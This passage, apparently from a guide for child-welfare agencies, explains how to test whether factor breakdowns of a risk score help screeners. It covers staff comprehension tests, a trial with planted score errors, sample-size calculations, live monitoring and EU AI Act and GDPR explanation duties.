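The last check is whether retraining the model changes the top factors. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated factors can be faithful, stable and complete at once, so some instability is unavoidable. To find where it occurs, the developer can retrain the model 20 times, each time on a different random sample of the records, and count how often a case's top factor stays the same. If housing support comes first in 11 runs and food support in nine, the screen shouldn't present either as the main reason for the score. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends disclosing such pairs in the technical documentation, but few screeners will read that, so it is better to merge the two factors into one line if they belong together.

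Other technical measures include how quickly a model's predictions become uncertain as researchers remove its most important factors. These measures can expose faults in the calculation, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that good results on them were not associated with greater clarity or confidence among reviewers. Breakdowns that concentrated on a few factors were associated with lower confidence, contrary to what designers usually assume.

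### Step 2: test understanding with staff

The sample questions below use the earlier breakdown for a child with an estimate of 15%. They assume the model is a logistic regression that doesn't use the current allegation. Staff should be able to see the breakdown while they answer, and every question should include the option "can't tell from this screen".

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Which factor moved this child's estimate the most? | Being under one year old |
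| What does the 15% refer to? | The chance of removal from home within two years |
| The breakdown lists "Two earlier referrals: −2". With no earlier referrals, would the estimate be higher or lower? | Lower |
| The family's court case ends tomorrow. Will the child be safer? | Can't tell: the breakdown doesn't show causes |
| The caller described a bruise. How much did it add to the estimate? | Nothing: the model has no information about it |
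| Will being under one add 8 points for the next baby too? | Can't tell: the amount depends on the case |

The agency should set a pass mark for each question, because even an average of five out of six could mean that everyone got the question about the court case wrong.

A test with 20 screeners is enough to find a serious problem. If eight of them wrongly think the child will be safer when the court case ends, the designer needs to rewrite the screen and test it on different people, since the first group will have learned the answers. But even if all 20 answer a question correctly, as many as 14% of staff could plausibly still get it wrong.

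### Step 3: compare decisions on past cases

Workers decide some past cases with no score, some with the score alone and some with the score and the breakdown. The agency removes names and anything that happened after the original decision. Each worker should decide cases under all three conditions, with software assigning the condition and the order at random. Reviewers in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study became faster with practice but not clearly more accurate, so a breakdown that always came last would seem to save time.

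The trial must include some scores that the agency knows are wrong. A 15% estimate isn't wrong just because the child was never removed. The agency can create errors, for instance by adding another man's referrals to a father's record and then recalculating the score and the breakdown. The case file must contain enough information for a careful worker to notice the error. The trial should also include correct records that mislead the model, such as those of a family that moved often because of army postings, since a breakdown may help workers with one kind of error and not the other.

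The agency also needs a reference answer for each case and a rule for which decision a score supports, such as screening in at 15% or more. It can then calculate four measures:

- **Accuracy:** the share of decisions that match the reference answer.
- **Overreliance:** the share of wrong scores that workers follow.
- **Wrongly rejecting a correct score:** the share of correct scores that workers go against.
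- **Confidence gap:** workers' average confidence minus their accuracy. For this, workers have to state the chance that each decision is right, from 50% to 100%. Ratings such as "weak" or "strong" don't allow the subtraction.

In the invented results below, the agency made one in five scores wrong. For the arm without scores, the table shows how often workers happened to agree or disagree with scores they never saw.

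| | No score | Score alone | Score with breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores rejected (out of 1,000) | 280 (28%) | 200 (20%) | 160 (16%) |
| Wrong scores followed (out of 250) | 95 (38%) | 125 (50%) | 165 (66%) |
| Accuracy | 70% | 74% | 74% |
| Average confidence | 72% | 76% | 83% |
| Confidence gap, in percentage points | +2 | +2 | +9 |

The score raises accuracy by 4 points. Adding the breakdown raises confidence by another 7 points but does not change accuracy, because workers accept 40 more correct scores and 40 more wrong ones.

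Whether this result is a failure depends on how many scores are wrong in live use. If only one in 20 were wrong and workers behaved as they did in the trial, accuracy would be 78.5% with the score alone and 81.5% with the breakdown. The extra confidence would then be mostly justified. The agency should estimate how often its live scores are wrong before it interprets the trial. It should also count wrong screen-outs and wrong screen-ins separately, because it might reject a 3-point gain in accuracy that came with more missed children.

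### How many decisions the trial needs

The number of decisions needed in each arm depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from p₁ to p₂ (80% power). For a rise from 70% to 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 decisions per arm.

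The formula treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same worker tend to be similar. To allow for this, the agency multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of decisions per worker in an arm and ρ (rho) measures how similar those decisions are. If ρ is 0.05 and each worker makes 11 decisions, the multiplier is 1.5 and the trial needs about 1,870 decisions per arm. With 41 decisions per worker, it would need about 3,750, so recruiting more workers is better than giving each one more cases.

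About 170 workers took part in decisions during the trial by Grimon and Mills. If 170 workers each decided 33 past cases, 11 in each arm, they would produce the 1,870 decisions needed per arm. At five minutes a case, this would take each worker almost three hours. The target of 1,870 is probably higher than necessary, because strict and lenient workers would appear equally in all three arms. The agency would still need several hundred different cases, or the result might reflect the peculiarities of a few families.

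Most offices are much smaller. Twelve screeners who each decide 30 cases would produce 120 decisions per arm, enough to detect a rise from 70% to about 85%. Nothing in the published experiments suggests that a breakdown would have such a large effect, so small agencies would have to run a trial together. Overreliance is harder to measure than accuracy because only cases with wrong scores count. With 250 such cases per arm, the trial could reliably detect only changes of about 12 percentage points or more, and allowing for similarity among decisions would raise that threshold.

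### When nobody knows the right answer

Suppose an agency investigated 300 of its 1,000 past referrals. It knows what investigators found in those cases, but for the other 700 it may know only whether someone reported the family again. If a worker in the trial wants to screen in one of the 700, the agency has no finding to compare with that decision.

Some of those 700 families may not have been safe. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California, most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. If the agency tests a breakdown only on the 300 investigated cases, it can't learn whether the breakdown helps staff find children whom earlier teams missed.

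Planted errors avoid part of the problem, because the agency knows that a score based on another man's record is wrong whatever later happened to the child. For other cases, experienced workers from a different office could read the full file without seeing the score and agree on a reference answer. These workers may overlook the same things as the screeners, and if they often disagree with each other, the trial can't measure accuracy precisely.

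Records from outside the agency can also help. The hospital data that Grimon and Mills used cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. But much neglect never leads to a hospital visit, and an investigation may have prevented a visit. The main result should therefore come from the planted errors, with the panel's answers as a second measure.

### Step 4: monitor live use

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge that controlled tests can't show how people adapt over time. An agency that decides to use a breakdown could start by showing it for randomly chosen households. It should record whether staff open the breakdown, because if a quarter of teams ignore it, its average effect will look smaller than its effect on those who read it. In Grimon and Mills's trial, where use was voluntary, teams consulted the tool in at least 73% of decisions.

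| What to record | How the figures could mislead |
|---|---|
| Overrides, with a reason for each | Fewer overrides could mean better scores or less thought |
| Data errors caught, and whether the breakdown helped | More errors caught could mean that the records are getting worse |
| Time spent on the breakdown and on the case file | A quicker decision could mean that staff read less of the file |
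| Overrides, errors and screen-ins for different groups of families | Small groups produce unstable figures |

Staff who override a score should give a specific reason, such as "the father's record belongs to someone else" or "the score leaves out the injury". Managers shouldn't set a target for overrides, since some Allegheny workers already felt pressure to go along with the score. Someone should also reread a random sample of decisions that matched the score, because staff rarely question those.

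Comparisons between groups should use families with similar scores. Without the tool, workers in Grimon and Mills's trial investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often, at rates similar to other low-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. An overall average could have hidden this. But only about 4% of the children in the trial were Black, so an agency with similar numbers might need several years of data for this comparison.

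The agency should decide before the launch what would make it withdraw the breakdown. For example, 20 workers could each decide ten past cases with wrong scores every quarter, half with the breakdown and half with the score alone. The agency would withdraw the breakdown if workers followed at least 10 percentage points more of the wrong scores with it in two consecutive quarters. If the breakdown made no difference and workers followed about half of the wrong scores, chance would produce a gap that large in about 9% of quarters, but in both of two given consecutive quarters less than 1% of the time. The rule is slow, however, because even if the breakdown made workers follow 15 points more of the wrong scores, the agency would withdraw it after the first two quarters only about 60% of the time.

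The agency should withdraw the breakdown immediately for some faults, such as when the screen shows another child's factors or when the contributions no longer add up. The software should let the agency turn off the breakdown without turning off the score, and one named manager should have the authority to do it.

### What European law requires

Agencies in the European Union also have to consider the AI Act. The duties below apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III of the Act lists the uses that can count as high-risk. An agency should take legal advice on whether the list covers its tool.

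According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a supplier must give the agency using its system instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where relevant, how well it works for particular groups and how to interpret its output. These instructions protect the agency directly and families only indirectly. A list of contributions could help with interpretation, but it can't satisfy the article alone because it contains no accuracy figures. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that suppliers who rely on SHAP rankings from a single model breach Article 13 when factors are correlated. That seems too strict, because the article requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" and doesn't mention a stable ranking.

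Article 14 is meant to protect people whose health, safety or rights a system could harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must enable the staff who oversee a system to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of overreliance and override the result. A breakdown may help staff interpret a score, but if it leads them to follow more wrong scores, it undermines that protection. The results of steps 2 and 3 would be better evidence of compliance than the breakdown itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on suppliers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of overreliance. The agency controls much of that context, such as when staff see the score, so it has good reason to run the tests itself.

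Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. A list of contributions explains the score but not the team's decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with the point that even an accurate list is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest or correct the decision.

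Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027 and the exemption for older systems may also cover Article 86.

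In case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice interpreted a law already in force, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Under the full judgment, which BAILII publishes, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer can see.

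A list of 460 contributions in log-odds would probably fail for the same reason as a formula. A short list in plain language would be better, but an entry such as "Two earlier referrals: −2" doesn't show how a different number of referrals would have changed the result, whereas a what-if statement does.

The right to this explanation could still change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), a post by a digital rights group, reports that a proposal to amend the GDPR was before the Council and Parliament in July 2026. For now, the ruling covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. It probably doesn't cover a team that discusses each case and makes its own decision, but this would be harder to argue for an office that almost always follows the score. The override records from step 4 would help show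 whether staff make their own decisions.
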